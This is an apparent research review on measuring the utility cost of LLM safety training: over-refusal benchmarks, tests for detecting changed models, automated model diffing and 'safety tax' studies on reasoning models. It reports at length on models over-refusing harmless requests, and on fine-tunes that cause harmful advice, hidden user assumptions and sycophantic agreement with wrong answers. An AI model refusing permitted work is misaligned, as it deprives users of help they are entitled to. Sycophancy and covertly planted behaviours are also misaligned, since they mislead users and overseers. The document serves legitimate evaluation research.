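*Beyond One Output* (2026), a study of how people compare models' outputs, found that participants wanted to see anywhere from a handful of replies to hundreds before judging how varied the replies were. Participants considered rare outliers especially important for reliability and safety, but a small random sample usually misses them.

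### Over-refusal tests

*XSTest* (2023) introduced the first widely used test of over-refusal. Its harmless prompts contain words that sound dangerous, and the paper attributes refusals to "lexical overfitting", excessive sensitivity to such words. One Llama 2 model refused to explain how to blow up a balloon, responding that the question was "not meaningful".

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists XSTest scores between 0.95 and 0.99 for six leading models, and Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page marks the test as saturated. These scores are also hard to interpret as over-refusal rates, because the 450 prompts include unsafe ones that a model should refuse.

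Newer tests are harder. OR-Bench has about 80,000 prompts, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* page, and separates harmless but sensitive requests from toxic ones. *FalseReject* (2025) added a test and training data for reducing over-refusal. A developer who trains on that data should use a different test, because otherwise the result may show only that the model has learned this style of prompt.

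In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) ran XSTest and OR-Bench on open models. Llama 3 8B refused 4.2% of the harmless prompts in XSTest and 11.1% in OR-Bench. In August 2026, Jordan gave the six commercial models prompts from ten public tests and counted a reply as a refusal only if two judges from other companies agreed. The classic over-refusal tests were close to saturated. But judging by the number of prompts Jordan repeated, the models still refused about 11% of the prompts that weren't clearly harmful, some of which were controversial.

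A low refusal rate on an older test doesn't mean that the model no longer over-refuses. Harder tests may also contain prompts that a careful person would hesitate to answer, so a refusal on those tests is weaker evidence of a fault.

XSTest is still useful for small open models, because defences can make them refuse many safe prompts. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) varied the safety data for Llama 3.1 8B. When the training replies contained only a statement of refusal, the model answered 48% of XSTest's safe prompts after 256 safety examples and 16% after 2,048. When the replies contained only the reason for refusing, it answered about 70% with either amount. Both versions complied with at most 3% of the harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard test, so the extra refusals added almost no safety on that measure.

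Comparisons between different models also suggest that over-refusal isn't simply a side effect of safety. Across the 21 open models that Al Hasan and Biswas tested on OR-Bench, over-refusal ranged from 0.26% to 40.70% and had almost no correlation (−0.03) with how often a model complied with harmful requests. Airavata, which refused the most harmless prompts, still complied with 11.7% of the harmful ones. But these models differ in far more than their safety training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of any one defence.

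A general test can miss over-refusal on topics close to the restricted subject. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested a range of models on biological research prompts and found refusal rates from 0.6% to 94.9%. Some prompts were risky enough to justify refusal, but three models refused more than half of the prompts written as legitimate research requests.

The measured over-refusal rate also depends on how the developer detects refusals. A classifier trained to spot harmful text is unsuitable because it correctly labels a needless refusal as safe. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) found that one such classifier, LlamaGuard-3, usually gave lower over-refusal rates than a search for stock refusal phrases. A phrase search also misses some refusals, namely those with unusual wording.

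Language models can judge refusals more flexibly. Al Hasan and Biswas used two models as judges and found that they produced similar over-refusal rates, but their verdicts on harmful replies did not agree closely.

Many replies fall between answering and refusing. *SafeConstellations* (2025) uses OR-Bench's label "indirect refusal" for replies that suggest alternatives without answering the question. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) grades severity from 1, a direct answer, to 5, a reply that lectures the user or refuses even safe related requests. These in-between replies can be common. In *RefusalBench*, models refused 30.2% of the prompts and only partly complied with another 15.8%. A defence that turns full answers into partial ones would do well on a test that counts only outright refusals.

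### Testing whether two sets of replies differ

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of replies could have come from the same model. It needs only the replies, so outsiders can use it on a commercial service that doesn't provide probabilities. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed one in *Model Equality Testing* to detect when a company has changed the model it serves without announcing it.

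Their test counts the positions at which two replies to the same prompt have the same token. Suppose two undefended replies match at 12 of 50 positions on average, two defended replies at 14, and a defended and an undefended reply at 10. The test statistic is 12 + 14 − 2 × 10 = 6. If both sets came from the same model, the three averages would be about equal and the statistic would be close to zero. To check whether 6 could be due to chance, the developer shuffles the labels "defended" and "undefended" many times and recalculates the statistic each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give 6 or more, the difference is statistically significant.

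Gao and colleagues tried this on 25 prompts with about ten 50-token replies each. The test detected compressed or watermarked models with a median power of 77.4%. After they fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct for just 42 steps on 1,000 programming examples, with a very low learning rate, the test had more than a 50% chance of detecting a change in how the model continued Wikipedia text.

A defence is usually a bigger change than that, so a significant result is almost guaranteed and does not measure usefulness. Token matching makes this worse, because if the defended model adds one word at the start of each reply, every later token shifts by one position and nearly all the matches disappear.

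Failing to find a difference is also weak evidence. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that the same test had less than 20% power to detect 8-bit copies of smaller models, and that running a model in different software could produce a false result.

Gao and colleagues note that the test can compare any feature of a reply, such as whether it passes an automatic check. If the developer compares whether the model refused, a significant result means that refusal rates changed on at least some prompts. The test statistic is also a rough measure of distance, so the developer can check whether the defence changed the model's replies more than a control fine-tune did.

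*DiFR* (2025) describes a later test for people who can run the reference model. For each prompt, the test samples one reply from the tested model and typically 100 from the reference model, then ranks the single reply among the others using the reference model's probabilities. If the two models are the same, every rank is equally likely. A developer with both sets of weights can measure KL divergence directly and has less need for either test.

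### Describing the differences automatically

All of these methods except reading, which is slow, depend on someone deciding what to look for. A language model can read thousands of pairs and propose differences that nobody expected. *VibeCheck* (2024), an early example, tests how well each proposed trait predicts which model wrote a reply and which reply people prefer. The preference test is useful for a defence because it suggests whether users would mind the change.

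*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares two models' replies to 1,000 WildChat prompts. A language model lists the differences within each pair of replies, software groups similar differences, and a language model summarises each group as a claim such as "Model A gives shorter answers". A judge then tests each claim on 500 new prompts. "Frequency" is the share of prompts where the judge sees the behaviour more in one model, and "accuracy" is the share of those prompts where that model is the one named in the claim.

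They first tried the method on a Qwen model that other researchers had fine-tuned to give risky financial advice. The method found the dangerous advice with 100% accuracy but a frequency of only 3.4%, or about 17 of the 500 prompts. It also found that the fine-tuning had unintentionally shortened replies to an average of 68 tokens, compared with 496 for the original model.

The second model was a version of Gemma fine-tuned to assume that the user is a woman. The method missed this assumption because few WildChat prompts elicited it. Instead it reported side effects: shorter and less detailed replies, some repetition and more factual errors. The claim about errors had a frequency of 26.5% and an accuracy of 72%, so the judge attributed the errors to the fine-tuned model on about 19% of prompts and to the original on about 7%, a difference of roughly 12 percentage points.

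Neither fine-tune was a defence, but a defence could also damage replies by making them shorter, vaguer and more repetitive. Kempf and colleagues also looked at the tokens where the KL divergence between the two models was highest, and mainly found differences in formatting.

The method can miss a change that its prompts don't bring out, so a developer testing a defence should add harmless questions close to the restricted subject. It can also report differences that aren't real. The developer can easily check simple claims by counting. When the method reported that a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used more tables, Kempf and colleagues counted them and found that the share of replies with a table had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%. For vaguer claims, the developer can run the method on two sets of replies from the undefended model and see how many "differences" it finds.

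## How large are the costs that have been measured?

In published studies, the effect of safety fine-tuning on utility ranges from no visible loss to a drop of almost 40 points in accuracy. The largest losses occurred in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Other studies found much smaller losses, sometimes in the same models, so the size of the loss seems to depend heavily on the details of the training.

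### The "safety tax" on reasoning models

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned s1.1-32B, a reasoning model that other researchers had built from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen chat model. They updated all of its weights in five passes through 1,000 safety examples. One version used DirectRefusal, a dataset they made, in which every harmful question has the same one-line thought ("I should not answer this question!") followed by a refusal. The other used examples from SafeChain, an earlier dataset with long chains of thought that differ from question to question. The figures are percentages.

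| Test | Undefended | DirectRefusal | SafeChain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 40.0 | 13.3 | 30.0 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 58.6 | 35.4 | 51.5 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 91.6 | 48.8 | 87.4 |
| Average accuracy | 63.4 | 32.5 | 56.3 |
| Harmful replies | 60.4 | 0.8 | 30.8 |

Fine-tuning on DirectRefusal lowered average accuracy by 30.9 points, and fine-tuning on SafeChain lowered it by 7.1. But the SafeChain model still gave harmful replies to 31% of the test prompts, so its smaller accuracy loss doesn't make SafeChain the more efficient dataset.

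The original table also has a row for the "base model", the Qwen chat model before the reasoning training, with an average of 40.8%. SafeChain would appear to have raised accuracy by about 16 points if that row were used as the baseline.

Some of the smaller differences amount to very few questions. The SafeChain model solved three fewer AIME problems than the undefended model and correctly answered 14 fewer of the 198 GPQA questions, and either gap could be luck. But it also got 21 fewer correct answers on MATH-500, and since all three scores fell, there was probably a real loss. Luck in the choice of questions can't plausibly explain the DirectRefusal losses.

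Huang and colleagues also tested two other 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and LIMO, on GPQA only. DirectRefusal lowered each model's score by about 15 points. SafeChain lowered the DeepSeek model's score by 1 point and LIMO's by 8. LIMO's rate of harmful replies went from 29.5% to 30.5%, so it lost accuracy without becoming any safer. The SafeChain replies came from a larger DeepSeek model, and Huang and colleagues suggest that safety data may do less damage when it resembles what the model would write anyway.

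The study didn't measure over-refusal or include a control fine-tune, so it is hard to say what the models lost. A model that has learned to think "I should not answer this question!" could fail a mathematics problem by refusing it, or by answering without its usual reasoning. *LoRA Is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (Xue and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) reports full fine-tuning of two other reasoning models on DirectRefusal and notes that models trained this way often refuse programming tasks. Part of the measured loss in reasoning may therefore be over-refusal, and the models may still have skills they no longer use.

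### The same recipe, measured again

In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) repeated the DirectRefusal fine-tune on s1.1-32B with the same learning rate and number of passes. The lead author of *Safety Tax* worked on both studies. The table shows the loss in percentage points.

| Test | *Safety Tax* | Xie and colleagues |
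|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 26.7 | 6.7 |
| GPQA | 23.2 | 24.7 |
| MATH-500 | 42.8 | 18.2 |

The GPQA losses agree well, but the MATH-500 losses differ by more than 24 points. Xie and colleagues allowed at most 5,000 tokens for reasoning and answer combined, which may explain why their undefended model solved 8 of the 30 AIME problems instead of 12. The token limit doesn't explain the MATH-500 gap, because the undefended model scored about 92% in both studies. The two groups may have graded answers differently, or one training run may have gone worse than the other.

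Xie and colleagues' smaller experiments also suggest that results may differ widely between runs. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model, s1.1-7B, on increasing amounts of DirectRefusal, and its accuracy fell from 56.6% with 100 examples to 16.4% with 600. In a second experiment, the model they trained on 600 unaltered examples scored 29.0%. If the 16.4% and 29.0% scores are from the same test, two apparently identical set-ups differed by almost 13 points. The safety tax in these models is clearly large, but a figure such as 30.9 points describes one training run and may not be typical of the method.

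### Changing fewer weights

Xue and Mirzasoleiman argue that full fine-tuning causes the loss because it changes the weights in many ways that safety doesn't require. They used rank-1 LoRA, the most restricted form of a method that trains a small set of added weights. In a weight matrix with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, full fine-tuning can change all 25 million weights independently. A rank-1 update is the product of one column of 5,000 numbers and one row of 5,000, so training sets only 10,000 numbers.

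The researchers trained DeepSeek's distilled 7- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen models on DirectRefusal, using both full fine-tuning and LoRA. This let them compare both methods with the same undefended model, although the models differ from those in *Safety Tax*. Full fine-tuning again reduced accuracy in science, mathematics and programming. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the best LoRA checkpoints scored higher than the undefended model on every task, and their safety score was about 0.03 lower than with full fine-tuning, on a scale from 0 to 1. For the larger model, LoRA caused a small but consistent loss of accuracy at about the same safety.

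The reported gain for the smaller model is weak evidence that LoRA improves reasoning. The researchers saved ten LoRA checkpoints, and the best score out of ten is partly luck. Averaging eight answers per question reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The large gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning is more convincing. But the comparison leaves out harmless requests that look dangerous, where a model trained only on refusals is most likely to fail.

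Xue and Mirzasoleiman also found a flaw in a common programming test. Its software starts each reply with a sentence announcing a Python script, which the model has to continue. This raises the defended model's score by preventing refusals, and lowers the undefended reasoning model's score by making it skip its reasoning. They suspect this is why SafeChain reported surprisingly good programming scores after safety training, and they removed the sentence from their own tests.

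### Rewriting the safety data

Xie and colleagues tested whether unfamiliar writing causes the damage. Before training, they had the undefended model rephrase each safety example's reasoning and answer. If a rewrite was too long or commented on the instructions, they used the original text instead. The table gives average accuracy for s1.1-7B on four tests, with the share of safe replies on three safety tests in brackets.

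| Safety dataset | Undefended | Original wording | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 57.8 (38.3) | 18.5 (99.5) | 48.7 (96.3) |
| STAR-1 | 57.8 (38.3) | 40.7 (98.4) | 44.1 (98.1) |
| R1-ACT | 57.8 (38.3) | 21.1 (98.4) | 42.3 (98.4) |

This is a good comparison because the undefended model and the training settings stay the same and safety is nearly equal. Rewriting recovered 30.2 points with DirectRefusal, but only 3.4 with STAR-1. The paper's headline gains are relative to the original wording. Models trained on the rewritten data still scored 9 to 16 points below the undefended model. On s1.1-32B, rewriting reduced the drop from 21.4 points to 8.3, though the model was slightly less safe.

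Rewriting may also change more than the style. DirectRefusal repeats one short thought 1,000 times, and asking a model to rephrase it probably produces longer and more varied reasoning. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) identifies another possible cause, which is that ordinary fine-tuning trains the model to imitate every token of a safe reply, although only a few determine whether it is safe. Its proposed method concentrates training on those tokens.

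In one of Xie and colleagues' experiments, safety training did not seem to reduce accuracy. They trained on the rewritten data using QLoRA, which trains LoRA weights on top of a 4-bit copy of the model. Accuracy rose from 57.8% to 59.2%, and safe replies rose from 38.3% to 98.7%. But QLoRA training on the original wording had almost no effect. All three of its safety scores and two of its four accuracy scores matched the undefended model's to the last decimal place, which suggests that something may have gone wrong in that run.

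Xie and colleagues measured over-refusal in models trained on the original wording. The undefended 7-billion-parameter model wrongly refused none of the XSTest prompts, while the DirectRefusal version wrongly refused 50.2%. Training on ten DirectRefusal examples gave almost the same rate, 48.2%. They don't report the rate for models trained on the rewritten wording, so we don't know how much over-refusal their own method causes.

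### Reasoning intact, harmless requests refused

In *RealSafe-R1*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) claim to make models safer "without compromising reasoning capability". They asked DeepSeek-R1 to reason about 15,000 harmful prompts and refuse them, then fine-tuned five smaller models on its responses. DeepSeek had already trained these models on R1's writing, so the new training text was close to their own style. Average accuracy on five general tests rose in four of the five models.

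The overall average in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) includes TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and scores on it rose by 3 to 8 points. On the other four tests, which cover mathematics, science and programming, average accuracy fell by 0.8 to 1.9 points in four models and rose by 1.2 in the fifth. The programming score fell in all five, by up to 3.6 points, or 6 of 166 problems. These losses are small and could partly be luck, but the overall average hides them. The paper warns readers about the average for this reason and treats the individual benchmarks as the main evidence.

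The losses on harmless requests were much larger. The table shows the share of XSTest's 250 safe prompts that each model fully answered.

| Model size (billion parameters) | Undefended | Defended |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 78.4% | 18.4% |
| 7 | 90.0% | 9.6% |
| 8 | 90.8% | 56.8% |
| 14 | 94.0% | 74.8% |
| 32 | 94.0% | 79.2% |

The RealSafe paper describes this as a "slight increase" in refusals. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the share of safe prompts that did not get a full answer rose from one in ten to nine in ten. The rate would be lower in everyday use, but such a model would be of little use to someone asking about medicines or computer security.

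The training data probably explains much of this, because every prompt in it was harmful. In *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,000 safety examples, with and without 100 harmless ones. Adding the harmless examples lowered the highest over-refusal rate across types of safety data from 54.7% to 12.0%, but raised the attack success rate from 1.3–2.0% to 4.0–7.3%. The harmless examples came from XSTest, as did the 150 different prompts used to measure over-refusal, so the improvement might be smaller on an unrelated test.

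### How much depends on the training

Zhang, Loye and colleagues tested six kinds of safety data on four reasoning models. The table shows average accuracy in mathematics and programming for three of them. The "RealSafe" data was generated with the instruction used for the RealSafe models. The "stricter" data was generated with an instruction that also told the source model to refuse immediately and not to waver. The last column is for data with a fixed refusal and no reasoning.

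| Model | Undefended | RealSafe | Stricter | No reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 58.4 | 58.6 | 58.9 | 58.4 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 47.2 | 46.3 | 41.9 | 44.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 80.0 | 80.0 | 76.6 | 66.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 73.5 | 75.6 | 73.4 | 54.4 |
| **Successful attacks, average** | 58.8 | 11.5 | 5.7 | 31.5 |

Fine-tuning on the RealSafe data stopped most of the previously successful attacks without clearly lowering accuracy. The stricter data halved the number of attacks that still succeeded, but average accuracy across the four models was 2.4 points lower than with the RealSafe data, and two models accounted for most of that difference. Zhang, Loye and colleagues say that reasoning was "largely unaffected". That description fits the two distilled Qwen models better than the Llama one, which lost accuracy with all six kinds of data.

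Fine-tuning on refusals without reasoning reduced performance the most, but not on every task. The 32-billion-parameter model's score on MATH-500 fell from 92.2% to 52.2%, while its programming score rose slightly. Qwen3-14B's programming score fell from 63.9% to 25.9%, while its MATH-500 score barely changed. A general loss of skill would probably have lowered both scores, so these models may instead have stopped reasoning on one kind of task. Reading their replies could confirm this.

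Another likely reason the studies disagree is the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. Zhang, Loye and colleagues got the best balance of safety and accuracy at 0.000005. Higher rates made the model less safe and much worse at reasoning. The RealSafe researchers used the same rate, while *Safety Tax* used a rate ten times higher, as did Xie and colleagues in their full fine-tunes.

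Both *Safety Tax* and *RealSafe-R1* tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on GPQA, which allows a rough comparison. Training on DirectRefusal at the high learning rate lowered the model's score by 15.2 points, while RealSafe training at the low rate left it unchanged at 61.5%. The studies used different datasets and safety tests, so the difference can't be attributed to the learning rate or the data alone. Still, the RealSafe result suggests that safety training doesn't have to lower a reasoning model's score by 15 points.

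The replies to *Safety Tax* differ in how directly they answer it:

| Reply | Same undefended model as *Safety Tax*? | Equal safety? |
|---|---|---|
| Xue and Mirzasoleiman | No, but they repeated the full fine-tune on their own models | Nearly |
| Xie and colleagues | In one experiment | Nearly |
| *RealSafe-R1* | One of five | Unknown, because the safety tests differ |
| Zhang, Loye and colleagues | One of four, on other accuracy tests | Unknown, because the safety tests differ |

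All these studies used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example replies. Huang and colleagues caution that their findings may not hold for reinforcement learning, which large developers also use. *SAVeR²* combines the two, starting with a supervised warm-up and then rewarding the model for replies that pass automatic checks.

### Seven defences compared

Mai and colleagues compared seven defences on seven chat models using their USEBench tests, which include the 570 knowledge questions (ten from each MMLU subject) and 500 innocent-looking prompts described earlier. Only two of the defences are fine-tunes. The other five check or alter the user's prompt without changing the weights.

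The study's headline result, a utility loss of 29%, is the drop in Llama 2's accuracy from 0.31 to 0.02 with PAT, a defence that adds protective text to each prompt. That is a loss of 29 percentage points, or more than nine-tenths of the model's correct answers, and safety training didn't cause it. Another prompt defence, ICD, lowered the same model's accuracy to 0.03. ICD shows the model an example of a refused request, and Llama 2 often responded to the example instead of the user's prompt.

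The fine-tunes had much smaller effects on accuracy:

| Model and fine-tune | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | False refusals before | False refusals after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral v0.2, SafeUnlearn | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.42 |
| Vicuna v1.5, SafeUnlearn | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| Llama 3, CST | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.95 |

As explained earlier, Mistral's gain came from answering in the required format. All three models refused many more harmless prompts.

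Mai and colleagues combine accuracy, resistance to attacks and willingness to answer harmless prompts into one index between 0 and 1. They conclude that fine-tuning performs best overall. Of the seven defences they tested, one fine-tune, SafeUnlearn, had the highest index, at 0.65, but the other, CST, had the lowest, at 0.31. With no defence, the index was 0.63.

These index values don't share a baseline. The figure for no defence averages all seven models, SafeUnlearn's averages two, and CST's comes from Llama 3 alone. Before the defence, Llama 3 had an accuracy of 0.66, a false refusal rate of 0.19 and an attack success rate below 5%, which gives an index of about 0.80. CST therefore lowered Llama 3's index from about 0.80 to 0.31, a much larger fall than if 0.63 is used as the baseline. Llama 3 was already so resistant to these attacks that CST could reduce their success rate very little.

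### What a KL penalty costs

In the studies of KL penalties, researchers worked on the reverse problem. They taught a model a new task and used the penalty to limit damage to its good behaviour elsewhere. The cost of the penalty is therefore how much worse the model learns the new task.

In one experiment in *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to give harmful medical advice, as a test case for teaching a model one narrow behaviour. They used about 300 examples of good behaviour to try to stop the harmful behaviour from spreading to other subjects. Adding these examples to the training data didn't help. Giving them more weight improved general behaviour but made the model learn the task less well. A KL penalty on the same examples gave one of the two best trade-offs among the seven methods they compared, but it didn't eliminate the trade-off.

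In the second experiment, a small Gemma model learned to find greatest common divisors from conversations in which the user's suggested answers were always right. It became better at arithmetic but also began to agree with users who were wrong. A KL penalty again looked promising, although the results varied a lot across six training seeds. Examples that corrected users about common divisors stopped the model from agreeing with wrong answers about them, but examples that corrected users about capital cities did not.

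*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, by Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, compared a KL penalty with three other methods on whether they prevented bad behaviour from spreading and whether the model could still learn harmless tasks. Mixing in general instruction data worked best, using the examples whose perplexity differed most between a well-behaved model and a badly behaved one. The KL penalty significantly hindered the learning of harmless tasks that differed from what the model already did.

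The two studies seem to disagree about mixing in ordinary data, possibly because Azarbal and colleagues used a few hundred examples without selecting them this way. They also got better results from a more varied set. Both studies found that the KL penalty can interfere with the new behaviour the developer wants. In a defence, that behaviour is refusing harmful requests, so a strong KL penalty on harmless prompts would probably reduce safety somewhat, especially on harmful prompts that resemble harmless ones, though neither study tested this directly.

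### Earlier defences and developers' own figures

Two defences from 2024 work on a model's internal activations. Circuit breakers, also called representation rerouting, train the model to divert its activations when it starts to produce harmful text. Latent adversarial training disturbs the activations during training and teaches the model to behave safely anyway. In the TAR paper's tests, circuit breakers lowered Llama 3 8B Instruct's conversation score by only 0.1 points, but that score is weak evidence of whether the model refuses harmless requests that look dangerous.

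Measurements of commercial models need to separate the effect of training from the effects of filters and instructions. A filter is a separate program that blocks certain prompts or replies. Running one model with the filter on and off measures how much utility the filter removes, since the weights don't change. The two over-refusal rates for Claude Opus 5 given earlier, with no system prompt and on claude.ai, are a similar comparison, so they don't show how much utility the model lost through safety training. Measuring that would require the checkpoint from before the training, which outsiders usually can't run.

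### What each study measured

The table covers this section's studies of safety fine-tunes. It gives accuracy changes in percentage points relative to the undefended model, from the largest loss to the largest gain or smallest loss. None of these studies reports log-likelihood on correct answers or the KL divergence between the defended and undefended models, so they measure lost utility almost entirely through wrong answers and refusals.

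| Study | Change in accuracy | Over-refusal | Distance from the undefended model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | −30.9 to −7.1 | Not measured | Not measured |
| Xue and Mirzasoleiman | Small loss to small gain with LoRA | Not measured | Overlap between weight changes and original weights |
| Xie and colleagues | −39.3 to +1.4 | Original wording only | Similarity of replies to mathematics problems |
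| *RealSafe-R1* | −1.9 to +1.2, without TruthfulQA | Measured | Not measured |
| Zhang, Loye and colleagues | −19.1 to +2.1 | Measured | Not measured |
| Mai and colleagues, fine-tunes only | −4 to +32, the gain from format | Measured | Not measured |
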